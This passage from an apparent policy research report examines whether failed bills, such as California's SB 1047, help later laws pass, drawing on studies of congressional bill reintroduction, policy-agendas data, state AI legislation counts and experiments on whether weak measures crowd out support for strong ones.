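Members also reintroduce bills that they don't expect to pass. Political scientists call this position-taking: using a bill to show voters, interest groups or colleagues where a member stands. One member of Congress told González-Aller that some bills are there only to keep an issue on the agenda: "Those ones you introduce and you're done." Reintroducing a bill takes little work. When González-Aller was a congressional fellow, she helped prepare a domestic abuse bill for reintroduction. The office sent the previous version to the House's legal drafters, who suggested little more than new section titles.

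Her most detailed case is the Health Equity and Accountability Act, a bill to reduce racial and ethnic differences in health. The Black, Hispanic and Asian Pacific American caucuses in Congress, which take turns sponsoring it, introduced it eight times between 2003 and 2018, and it died in committee every time. Its supporters knew after 2010 that a Republican House would not pass it. They told her they kept reintroducing it partly to have an up-to-date text ready if the politics changed, and partly to show their voters and colleagues that they had not given up. A regression that treats each introduction as an attempt to pass a law will make persistence look more futile than it is.

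Reintroduced bills also did worse among bills that the House had already passed. A bill that passes the House can still be hopeless, because the House sometimes passes bills that its leaders know the Senate will reject, as it did many times with the repeal of the Affordable Care Act.

Other results in the dissertation fit this explanation. Members with more extreme political views were more likely to introduce bills that they later repeated. Repeats were most common on divisive subjects such as civil rights, social welfare, labour and health, and least common on subjects such as defence, public lands and foreign trade, where a larger share of bills becomes law.

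### Successes that a count of titles misses

Matching bills by title and sponsor also leaves out some of the bills that matter most here. González-Aller gives the domestic abuse bill as an example. Between 1996 and 2013, Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard introduced twelve bills to protect the jobs and incomes of people who had survived abuse. The bills had five different titles, so five of the twelve count as new. The 2003 bill was the fifth attempt, but it was the first under the proposal's third title, so it was counted as a first attempt.

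If she had applied the same rule to California, SB 53 would have counted as a new bill because its title differed from SB 1047's. She would have recorded SB 1047 as a failed bill that was never reintroduced and SB 53 as a bill that passed on its first attempt. Together they would have slightly raised the success rate of new bills and added nothing to the data on reintroduced ones.

This could bias the results if it happens often. A sponsor who rewrites a bill to win over its opponents has good reason to rename it too. Bills that keep their old titles would then tend to be unrevised, which would make reintroduction look less effective than it is. But a new name doesn't always mean a revised bill. Roybal-Allard's bill changed its name several times with little change in substance.

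The House data also miss successes when the Senate's version of a bill becomes law. Roybal-Allard and Senator Chris Dodd sponsored matching bills on screening newborn babies in three Congresses in a row, and no committee acted on any of them. In the next Congress, both chambers took up the subject and the president signed Dodd's bill. Roybal-Allard's bill still counts as a failure in the House data.

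Bills that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises defence spending, cause an error in the other direction. Committee leaders usually sponsor these bills. With the year removed from the title, this year's defence bill looks like a retry of last year's, even though last year's became law. These errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much, so the coefficients are a poor guide to the chances of a bill that its sponsor has seriously revised.

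### Which failures come back

Researchers can find some of the renamed bills by comparing texts instead of titles, as *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* does. Its results on cosponsors suggest that members consider who supports a bill as well as how many do. Early supporters and supporters on the relevant committee carry more weight. Public and media attention also makes reintroduction more likely. *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), an earlier version of the study that covers 2003 to 2019, found that members gave extra weight to support from their own party.

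González-Aller found that reintroduced bills do worse than new ones. They should do better if members mainly brought back the failures with the best chance of passing, so members probably choose many of their retries for other reasons. Keen support from the sponsor's own party is a good reason to try again, but it doesn't supply the votes the bill lacked the first time.

A defeat that gets a lot of press coverage, as SB 1047's did, is therefore more likely than most to be followed by another attempt. But these studies examine what leads members to reintroduce bills, and a bill can have all of those features and still have no chance of passing.

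Most proposals aren't reintroduced many times. For *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Paul Burstein, Shawn Bauldry and Paul Froese drew a random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989 and 1990. They compared official summaries to find identical or nearly identical bills, which they counted as one proposal. They traced each proposal from its first appearance until Congress enacted it or members stopped introducing it, and found that the proposals were generally on the agenda for only a short time.

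Sixty proposals from one Congress is a small sample, but González-Aller found a similar pattern in a much larger one. About 80% of the proposals in her data appeared only once, and about 5% appeared three times or more. Only a few per cent of House bills become law, so nearly all of the proposals that appeared once failed, and their sponsors never reintroduced them under the same title.

Important bills may be different. Cameron found that Congress mostly revived vetoed bills when they were consequential. In González-Aller's data, however, the odds that a member would repeat a bill were about 46% lower if it was prominent, probably because prominent bills pass much more often the first time and fewer need a second attempt. We therefore can't infer from her result what happens to a prominent bill after it fails.

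### Failed bills inside other laws

Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, searched two decades of laws for complete bills that Congress had inserted into other bills. They call these bills hitchhikers. About half of the bills that became law were hitchhikers.

Most bills still fail even when hitchhikers are counted. If 300 of 10,000 bills pass on their own and roughly another 300 pass inside those bills, the success rate rises from 3% to 6%. Counting hitchhikers matters most for members with little power. It doubles the number of members with at least one success, and the sponsors of hitchhikers are much more likely to belong to the minority party or to hold no leadership post. LegBranch adds that hitchhikers attract less notice than bills that pass alone, so legislators probably judge them more on their merits and less by party.

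Casas and his colleagues counted only whole bills that became law in the same Congress. Their hitchhikers therefore stalled under one bill number and passed under another within two years. The count leaves out failed bills that return inside another law years later, or that survive only in part. Those bills are closer to this report's question.

John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nick Stramp looked for parts of failed bills in the Affordable Care Act by comparing every section of the law with every section of the bills that did not become law in the same Congress. They found hundreds of connections. Many provisions had first appeared in Republican bills, although no Republican voted for the final law. One of these provisions, on nursing home transparency, came from years of bipartisan committee work.

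The Health Equity and Accountability Act has never passed as a bill, but parts of it went into the Affordable Care Act. The congressional caucuses behind it had introduced it three times before the health debate began in 2009, and by then they had a detailed text, a subcommittee hearing and a network of supporting groups. But in 2009 the sponsors also belonged to the majority party in both chambers and had a sympathetic president, so they might have won similar provisions with a new bill. The earlier attempts left them better prepared, but that benefit came from working on the bill, not from its failure.

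Sometimes a stalled bill passes once a more powerful sponsor takes it up. In the 1960s, Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety, but it stalled in committee despite having 12 cosponsors. Warren Magnuson, the committee's chair, had been through a hard election and was looking for an issue to champion. Early the next year he introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and steered it into law in 1966. In the terms of the bargaining models, a veto player had changed sides, though nothing in this account suggests that Ribicoff's bill persuaded him.

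The law that made American health insurers treat mental illness like other illnesses took longer. González-Aller counts more than twenty bills on the subject between 1996 and 2008. Both chambers passed a version in the last Congress of that period, but the compromise between them stalled in the summer of 2008. On September 29, the House voted down the government's rescue of the banks. Senate leaders then attached the rescue to the mental health bill, and campaigners lobbied 51 House members who had cosponsored the health measure but voted against the rescue. The combined bill passed. The mental health bill could be used this way only because twelve years of attempts had produced a finished text and a long list of supporters. But its passage also depended on a financial crisis that nobody could have planned on.

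Researchers will soon find such cases more easily. According to the Library of Congress' *Congress.gov Enhancements for August of 2026* (2026), the official database of federal bills now labels bills whose text is contained in another bill that became law. It also links reintroduced bills, but only if they come from consecutive Congresses and have the same sponsor, the same official title and almost the same text. That rule is even stricter than González-Aller's and will miss almost every reintroduced bill that its sponsor has rewritten.

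### State bills

There is much less research on state legislatures, although most AI safety bills have been state bills. The data exist, since *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States* classified about 1.8 million bills from 1987 to 2018, but it used them to score individual lawmakers and not to study what happened to failed bills.

The closest study is d'Urso's conference poster *Strategic failure?*, which compared the texts of more than 12,000 immigration bills from all 50 states between 1990 and 2016, looking for shared five-word sequences. Legislators did not reuse language very often. They reused language from failed bills more than from successful ones, but language from failed bills seldom appeared in successful ones. This is some evidence against the idea that failed bills serve as drafts for later laws.

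D'Urso's poster has two weaknesses for this question. It classes vetoed bills as successful, along with enacted ones, so it doesn't cover what happens after a veto. It also relies on a search for matching phrases, which will find little if a successor keeps a failed bill's duties but changes nearly all of its wording.

Matching phrases can also suggest a connection that isn't there. d’Urso found that, in the passages compared, a 2010 Arizona immigration law shared 52% of its language with a Rhode Island bill that had died in committee. Arizona's legislators may have borrowed from Rhode Island, or both may have used a text that someone else had written. Advocacy groups often circulate model bills for legislators to copy. ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compared the text of AI bills and found that the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, was very similar to a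 model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organisation. A handful of bills each year from 2023 to 2025 resembled the same model. If one of these bills fails and a similar one passes elsewhere, the similarity may come entirely from the model, and the first bill's failure may not have contributed to the second's passage.

### Moderate bills go further

None of these studies measures how ambitious the bills were. Researchers usually need a vote on a bill to place it on a left-right scale, and most failed bills never get one. But interest groups often declare support or opposition as soon as a member introduces a bill. In *Pivots or Partisans?*, Crosson, Lorenz and Furnas (2025) combined these declarations with data on cosponsors and votes to estimate the positions of 1,007 bills from 2007 to early 2017, and of the status quo that each bill would have changed.

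Moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones. The most effective lawmakers wrote bills close to the views of the chamber's median member, even when they would have preferred something else. In a draft of the same paper, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2023) reported that more than 80% of the bills never received a vote. They also reported that 3.4% became law, compared with 2.8% of all bills in the period, so the sample's passage rate was fairly typical. The sample leaves out bills that few interest groups cared about, which makes it more relevant to a contested subject like AI safety.

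Moving an ambitious bill towards the median should improve its chances of passing, but its sponsor has to give up some of what it would achieve. A bill that achieves half as much must be more than twice as likely to pass to be worth more on average.

"Moderate" in this research means close to the political centre. A strict safety rule that both parties liked would count as moderate, so the finding doesn't imply that an AI bill has to lose its strongest duties to pass. A sponsor might do better to find out which duties divide the parties and give those up first.

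Crosson and his colleagues also compared different bills rather than successive versions of the same bill. They found that moderate bills tend to get further than partisan ones, but their comparison can't show whether a moderate bill does better after a more ambitious one has failed.

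## Policy-agendas data on how long issues wait

A study that follows individual bills loses track of a proposal when its title, sponsor or wording changes. Political scientists can avoid this problem by counting everything Congress does on a subject, such as health or the environment, over several decades. These counts can't show that one bill grew out of another, but they do show how long Congress takes to pass a law on a subject and what else happens in the meantime.

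### What the datasets record

The largest collection of policy-agendas data belongs to the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of research teams that sort government activity in many countries by topic. It grew out of the Policy Agendas Project, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones began in the United States. The American files cover bills, hearings, laws, roll-call votes, executive orders and news stories. The hearings file starts in 1946 (Policy Agendas Project, *Congressional Hearings*, 2025), and the laws file starts in 1948 (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, *Public Laws Data Codebook*, 2015). For bills, researchers use Scott Adler and John Wilkerson's Congressional Bills Project, which covers bills introduced in Congress since 1947.

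Coders give each item a major topic, such as health or defence, and a narrower subtopic. Because the files share these topics, a researcher can compare yearly counts of news stories, bills, hearings and laws on the environment and see which rose first.

The codes record only a law's subject, so a law that bans a pesticide and a law that permits it each count as one law on the same subject. The data can therefore help show whether a later law passes, but they contain almost nothing about how strong it is.

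### Long waits and large changes

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones traced public and media attention to nine issues, including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They argued that policy on a subject usually changes little for years and then a great deal in a short time, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, after a theory in evolutionary biology. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most of them to small groups of specialists who are content with the current rules. When a subject suddenly attracts attention, newcomers who want change get involved, and the specialists can lose control of it.

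*Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) gives Social Security, the American public pension, as an example. After Congress amended the programme in 1939, two presidents urged it to go further, committees held hearings and approved bills, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. But Congress made only two very minor changes in eleven years. In 1950, it raised benefits by 77% and extended coverage to many more people.

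Jones and his colleagues attribute such waits to friction, mainly the difficulty of getting enough people to agree. It is easier to get a hearing on a bill than a vote, and easier to get a bill through one chamber than to make it law. They compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds the earth's plates in place while pressure builds, until the plates jump. Tsebelis's veto player theory also explains why the status quo lasts, but the friction theory adds the prediction that change will tend to be large when it finally comes.

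If the theory is right, the later stages of lawmaking should have more years of near-stability and more extreme jumps than the early stages. Jones and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is high when most changes are tiny and a few are huge. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of each year's distance from the average change, divided by the square of the average squared distance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If the number of laws on a subject changes by 10% every year, rising as often as it falls, the kurtosis is 1. If the number stays the same for 18 years, rises by 50% in one year and falls by 50% in another, the kurtosis is 10.

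They calculated the yearly percentage change for each of about 20 topics since the 1940s and pooled the results. As a check on kurtosis, they also estimated how quickly large increases become rarer with size. A lower slope on this measure means very large increases are less rare.

| Series | Kurtosis | Slope for increases |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.89 |
| Senate hearings | 28.4 | 0.65 |
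| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.58 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.51 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.45 |
| Federal budget authority | 85.3 | Not comparable |

News coverage is much steadier than lawmaking, and budgets jump the most, as the theory predicts. The results in the middle of the table fit the theory less well. Kurtosis is higher for hearings than for laws, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and executive orders look about as steady as the news. Jones and his colleagues think kurtosis is too sensitive to a few extreme values and put more trust in the slopes, which place every stage roughly where they expected.

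Some of the difference may arise because small counts tend to swing more in percentage terms, and the data contain about 18 laws for each topic and year but about 42 House hearings. The long quiet periods and sudden jumps in the data also can't prove that friction is the cause. Jones and his colleagues acknowledge that bandwagons, in which people copy one another, would produce the same pattern.

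*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction also increases towards the later stages of policymaking in Belgium and Denmark, whose institutions are quite different from those of the United States. *Measuring the Stasis* argues that growing polarization in Congress has made the quiet periods longer and the bursts of change less frequent.

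Friction could produce a long run of failed bills followed by a major law even if the failures contributed nothing, which is close to the hypothesis that defeat has no effect. Members would keep introducing bills because the problem persists, and one would pass when the pressure was great enough. By contrast, Cameron found that the next bill after a veto was usually weaker. Both patterns can occur because a bill that returns a year later usually faces the same president, while one that returns after a decade may face a new president and a worse problem.

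### Softening up and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon thought failed bills accomplished something. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews from the late 1970s with congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health or transport. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. People start to worry about a problem for one set of reasons, specialists work on their favourite proposals for another, and elections change who holds power. A major law becomes possible when all three line up, which Kingdon called a policy window. Some windows open on schedule, such as when a programme comes up for renewal, and others follow an election or a disaster. They usually close quickly.

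A policy window is too short for anyone to write a good bill and build support for it from nothing. People who want a law have to prepare before the window opens, which Kingdon called softening up. They give speeches, publish papers, arrange hearings and introduce bills they don't expect to pass, until colleagues who found the idea strange get used to it. A failed bill can also leave a draft whose worst flaws opponents have already pointed out.

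Kingdon repeated his interviews over four years, so he could watch subjects gain and lose attention instead of relying entirely on people's memories of how a law came about. He also wrote 23 case studies, some of them about ideas that had not taken off. His research is good evidence that people in Washington prepare in this way and believe that it works, but weaker evidence that it does work, because someone who has spent ten years on a bill that finally passes will naturally think those years mattered.

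Critics object that Kingdon's account is hard to refute because it can attribute a prepared bill's passage to an open window and its failure to a closed one, or to sponsors who had not softened up their colleagues enough. Jones and his colleagues say, for example, that a window for expanding Social Security existed in the 1940s, since expansion would have raised money during the war and eased inflation. Supporters had also spent years on bills and hearings, yet Congress did nothing until 1950. A defender of Kingdon could reply that the window was never open because Republicans had serious objections, but on that reasoning we can identify a window only after a law has passed.

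A researcher could test the theory by defining in advance what counts as a window, such as the start of any Congress in which one party newly controls both chambers and the presidency, and then comparing proposals that had years of preparation with proposals that did not. The number of earlier attempts would be a poor measure of preparation, since the many attempts to pass a mental health insurance law produced a finished text, while the many votes to repeal the Affordable Care Act may not have.

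### Whether failed bills or attention come first

If softening up works, bursts of failed bills should come before laws on the same subject. In the Social Security case, the burst came nine years before the law. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 but only 17 in 1943, so the bills did not build up steadily to passage. Jones and his colleagues describe attention as going from intense to absent during the wait.

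In other cases the bills and the laws came at almost the same time. *Measuring Aggregate Policy Priorities of the U.S. House of Representatives* (Waggoner, 2021) uses the Congressional Bills Project to estimate how much priority the House gave each subject from 1947 to 2016. Environmental bills jumped between 1969 and 1972, at the start of the modern environmental movement. Congress passed the Marine Mammal Protection Act and the Coastal Zone Management Act in the same period, and the Endangered Species Act soon after. Health bills peaked in 1999 and 2000, and again in 2009 and 2010, when Congress passed the Affordable Care Act.

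Waggoner suggests that the debate over the health law led members to introduce more health bills. If so, the prospect of a law led to some of the failed bills, not the reverse. The environmental bills are no easier to interpret, because public concern could have led to both the failed bills and the laws that passed.

Neither Waggoner nor Jones and his colleagues separate the effect of failed bills from the effect of attention, so a simple count could credit failed bills with an effect that attention caused. Suppose that 40% of subjects with heavy news coverage get a major law within four years, compared with 5% of the rest, and that failed bills make no difference. Suppose also that heavy coverage encourages members to introduce bills, so that 80% of subjects with a burst of failed bills have heavy coverage, compared with 20% of the others. Then 33% of the subjects with a burst will get a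 law, compared with 12% of the others. Comparing subjects with equal coverage would show that the bursts had no effect.

The agendas datasets contain most of what such a comparison needs, but the comparison could also err in the opposite direction, by understating how much a failed bill helps later ones. A failed bill can itself attract coverage, as SB 1047 did. If that coverage helps a later law pass, a researcher who holds coverage constant will remove a real benefit of the first bill. The best approach would be to measure attention before the bill is introduced, which is easier with monthly data than with yearly counts.

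### Yearly counts of AI bills

Attention to AI and the number of AI bills have both risen quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. It links the jump to the generative AI tools released to the public in late 2022.

State legislatures have produced most of the bills. The bill counts below come from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and, for 2026, from its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026). For laws, the table adds counts by Stanford HAI, whose earlier figures are in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, whose director reported the center's count in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026).

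| Year | State AI bills introduced (MultiState) | Laws (MultiState) | Laws (Stanford HAI) | Laws (Brennen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | – | 49 | – |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 131 | – |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 145 | 150 | 159 |
| 2026 | 1,561 by March | – | – | 109 by July 1 |

The National Conference of State Legislatures has recorded similar growth. It counted over 1,000 AI bills introduced in 2025 and over 800 in 2026 by March 20, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites the conference's narrower count of bills about the private sector, which rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025.

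Congress has been less active. MultiState counted 107 AI bills there in 2024, and Stanford HAI found that only 25 AI-related federal bills became law from 2016 through 2025.

The state figures depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState includes bills on driverless cars, facial recognition and committees that study AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It found 210 in 2025, of which 20 had passed both chambers or become law. The growth in new laws also depends on the definition. Between 2024 and 2025, their number rose by 46% in MultiState's count but by only 15% in Stanford HAI's, though Stanford HAI may have changed its method between editions.

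Very few of these laws concern catastrophic risk. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* sorted 144 laws from that year by what they require. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 required nothing of anyone, and 22 applied only to government. The other 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI, and two of those, in California and New York, were safety laws for frontier developers. The yearly total could double or halve without any change in the number of AI safety laws.

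Legislative calendars also distort comparisons between years. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. In 21 of the states that met in 2026, unfinished bills from 2025 did not carry over, so a tracker that counts introductions would count a reintroduced proposal twice.

Even so, more bills have not brought proportionally more laws. By MultiState's count, about 16% of the AI bills introduced in 2024 became law, and 12% of those introduced in 2025. Brennen counted 109 state AI laws enacted in 2026 by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, although legislators had introduced more bills. Failed bills may have used up time and goodwill, but there are other possible explanations. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump threatened to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal money from them, and Brennen thinks this may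 have discouraged some states.

Legislators may also have learned from defeats in ways that the totals don't show, because a broad bill and a narrow one count the same. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that state lawmakers were returning with narrower bills after governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed broader ones, which fits the bargaining models.

Two examples from 2026 suggest that new laws can follow either failed bills or successful ones. Several bills that would have made data centres submit to audits of their energy or water use failed in 2025, and Brennen reports that legislators enacted several new oversight, audit or disclosure requirements the next year. Also in 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 more, most of which built on those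 two. Public concern was also growing in both cases.

Four years is too short to tell whether AI policy follows the pattern of long waits and sudden bursts. The friction studies used about fifty years of data on many subjects, while the AI counts cover one subject during a single surge of attention. A similar count for the first four years after the 1939 Social Security amendments would have included dozens of failed bills but not the law that passed in 1950.

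## Experiments on whether weak measures reduce support for strong ones

A weak AI law can hold back a stronger one (lock-in) only by changing what people want or what they can get. Yearly counts of bills can't show whether a weak law will do this, but experiments can test for some of these changes. Researchers show some people a weak measure, show others nothing, and ask everyone about a strong measure. Because they assign people at random, an election or a scandal can't explain the difference between the groups. If the people who saw the weak measure support the strong one less, the weak measure has "crowded out" some support for it.

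### Companies' own rules

Companies that expect a law sometimes adopt milder rules of their own. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this reduces support for stricter regulation in experiments with voters, government officials, and activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which is easier to arrange among a handful of frontier AI developers than among thousands of factories.

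Voluntary rules can reduce support for a law even if nobody is fooled. Suppose that companies' voluntary rules do as much as a law at 2 on the line used earlier for the bargaining models. When the status quo was 0, a governor whose favourite is 3 would have signed anything up to 6. Now the status quo is only one step from that favourite, so the governor will sign nothing above 4. The companies have accepted rules at 2 to avoid a law at 6. This works only if the governor expects the voluntary rules to last. If the companies are likely to drop them once the threat of a law has passed, the status quo is still close to 0. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical article on the same problem, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

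Private rules can also lead to public ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, accepts that crowding out is a valid concern but cites airbags, which insurers promoted and then lobbied the government to require more widely. A company that already follows a rule may likewise want its competitors to follow it.

### A green nudge and a carbon tax

A weak government measure resembles a diluted law more closely than a company's promise does. In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on one such measure, a "nudge" that would make electricity companies put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither,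 so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge.

Later experiments varied the order of the decisions instead. Some people decided on the tax before they heard about the nudge, and others decided on the nudge first. The researchers also ran the same test with pensions, using automatic enrolment in a savings plan as the nudge and an expansion of Social Security as the strong measure.

| What the researchers compared | People | Support for the strong measure without the nudge, or before it | With the nudge, or after it | Significant at 5%? |
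|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax alone or with the green nudge | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| The same, stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| The same, in another sample | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Tax alone or with the pension nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
| Tax first or green nudge first | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Social Security first or pension nudge first | 401 | 59% | 41% | Yes |
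| Tax first or green nudge first, policy-school graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Social Security first or pension nudge first, policy-school graduates | 320 | 64% | 54% | No |
| Tax first or green nudge first, final experiment | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Pooling the climate results gives an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but not trivial. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so the climate effect wasn't simply reluctance to adopt two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so weak measures seem to reduce support for strong ones but not the reverse.

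The final experiment also tested two ways to prevent the effect. When the researchers told people that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly, 72% supported the tax even though they had decided on the nudge first. When people learned instead that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, 73% did. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80% throughout. Hagmann and his colleagues conclude that nudges give people false hope of solving a problem without paying much, and that accurate information corrects this.

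If the same is true of AI laws, a sponsor could reduce the risk of lock-in by being frank about how little a weak bill does. But a sponsor trying to pass a bill has good reason to make it sound important, and so does a governor who has just signed it.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, gives similar advice about campaigns to change people's habits. She recommends describing a habit's effects accurately, presenting it as a step towards a larger goal, and choosing habits clearly related to the policies one wants. This last recommendation seems to conflict with the carbon tax experiments, in which only the related nudge reduced support for the tax, but people may respond differently to habits than to policies.

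### Studies that did not find the effect

Later research is mixed. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 303 people in Iran and 308 students in Australia each rated ten climate policies. One group saw eight changes that individuals could make and two government measures, another saw two individual changes and eight government measures, and a comparison group saw five of each. In the second, about 625 Australian adults saw eight individual measures, eight government measures or a science quiz. In both experiments, support for government policies was about the same across groups.

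These results weaken the general claim that small measures reduce support for large ones, but they don't overturn the carbon tax results. Participants rated a list of ideas but never decided whether to adopt a weak measure, and making that decision might be what leads people to feel the problem is being handled. The first experiment also had only about 100 people per group in each country, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. The second experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one.

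The earlier studies that Ghasemi and colleagues review also disagree. In one, people who filled in a checklist of their energy-saving habits became less supportive of raising carbon taxes. In another, recalling past green behaviour reduced support for a carbon tax at first, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people reflected on how the behaviour fitted their values. Most of this research concerns what people do at home. Someone who recycles may start to see themselves as caring about the environment, and so want more done. It is less clear that a weak law passed by a legislature would change how voters see themselves.

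### Extreme demands that make moderate ones look better

An ambitious bill could also help a later, weaker one by making it look reasonable. The closest experiments are about protest movements, in which a "radical flank" is a group more extreme than the rest. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's aims and its tactics separately.

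In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either marched peacefully or used tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks in blood. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either marched or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table gives average support for the moderate group. The two experiments measured this support on different scales.

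| The first group's aims and tactics | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment. This effect was half the size of the average carbon tax effect. Radical aims did not significantly change support in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want.

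This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a failed bill will make the next one look moderate. Supporters of a bill such as SB 1047 pursue an ambitious aim by ordinary means, so the third row of the table is the closest match. Support in that row is slightly higher than in the first, but the difference could be due to chance. The results don't rule out a small benefit, and a detailed bill may make a stronger impression than a line in a group's mission statement.

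The design probably made a benefit easier to find, because people read about both groups within minutes. Simpson and his colleagues point out that with a longer gap, people might blend their impressions of the two instead of contrasting them. Opponents may encourage this by presenting the moderates as extremists in disguise, as when a lobbyist calls a new bill "the old one with a different number".

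Other experiments on radical tactics had less consistent results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people read fake newspaper articles, one about a British campaign over university catering (485 participants) and the other about an American campaign against fracking (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment. In the American one, it reduced support for the radicals, and people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the tactics. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six further experiments, by Matthew Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. So the same protest can help a moderate group but harm the movement as a whole, although Simpson and his colleagues found no loss of support for the wider cause.

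Psychologists have also studied whether people who refuse a large request are more likely to agree to a smaller one. In a 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues approached 72 people on a university campus. They asked some of them to counsel young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years, and all of them refused. They then asked the same people to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and half agreed. By comparison, 17% agreed among people who heard only the zoo request, and 25% among those who heard the larger request described but did not have to refuse it.

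In a follow-up, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. People were apparently returning a concession, not just judging the second request small compared with the first. Later reviews found that the effect also weakens as more time passes between the requests. Wiener sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53, so the same person made both requests, but they came a year apart, and any obligation the governor felt to return a concession had time to fade. A governor also has advisers, a public record and many other people asking for things, so a feeling of obligation is likely to matter much less to a governor than to a student approached on campus.

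### Experiments and polls on AI regulation

Researchers have begun to run experiments on AI rules, though the ones described here do not directly test whether weak measures reduce support for strong ones. For the largest, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

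Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Putting governments in charge instead of companies had only about a quarter of that effect, and for AI in the workplace people had no clear preference. People also rated proposals for self-regulation above the midpoint of the scale on average. Many people seem to want AI to be safe without minding much who sets the rules, so a credible voluntary scheme might satisfy some of the demand for a law.

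American voters show a clearer preference when asked directly. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, 62% preferred standards led by government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. The two results are compatible because the experiment measures how much one feature changes people's choices when other features also vary, while poll respondents chose based on that feature alone.

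The same poll contains a result that looks like crowding out but could occur without anyone changing their mind. 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% did when the alternative was one with safety rules. Suppose no rules is at 0 on a scale of strictness, the safety rules are at 6 and a ban is at 10, and voters prefer whichever option is closest to their own position. Everyone above 5 prefers a ban to no rules, but only those above 8 prefer it to the safety rules. Voters between 5 and 8 switch because they now have an option they like better. Hagmann and his colleagues avoided this problem by letting people choose both measures.

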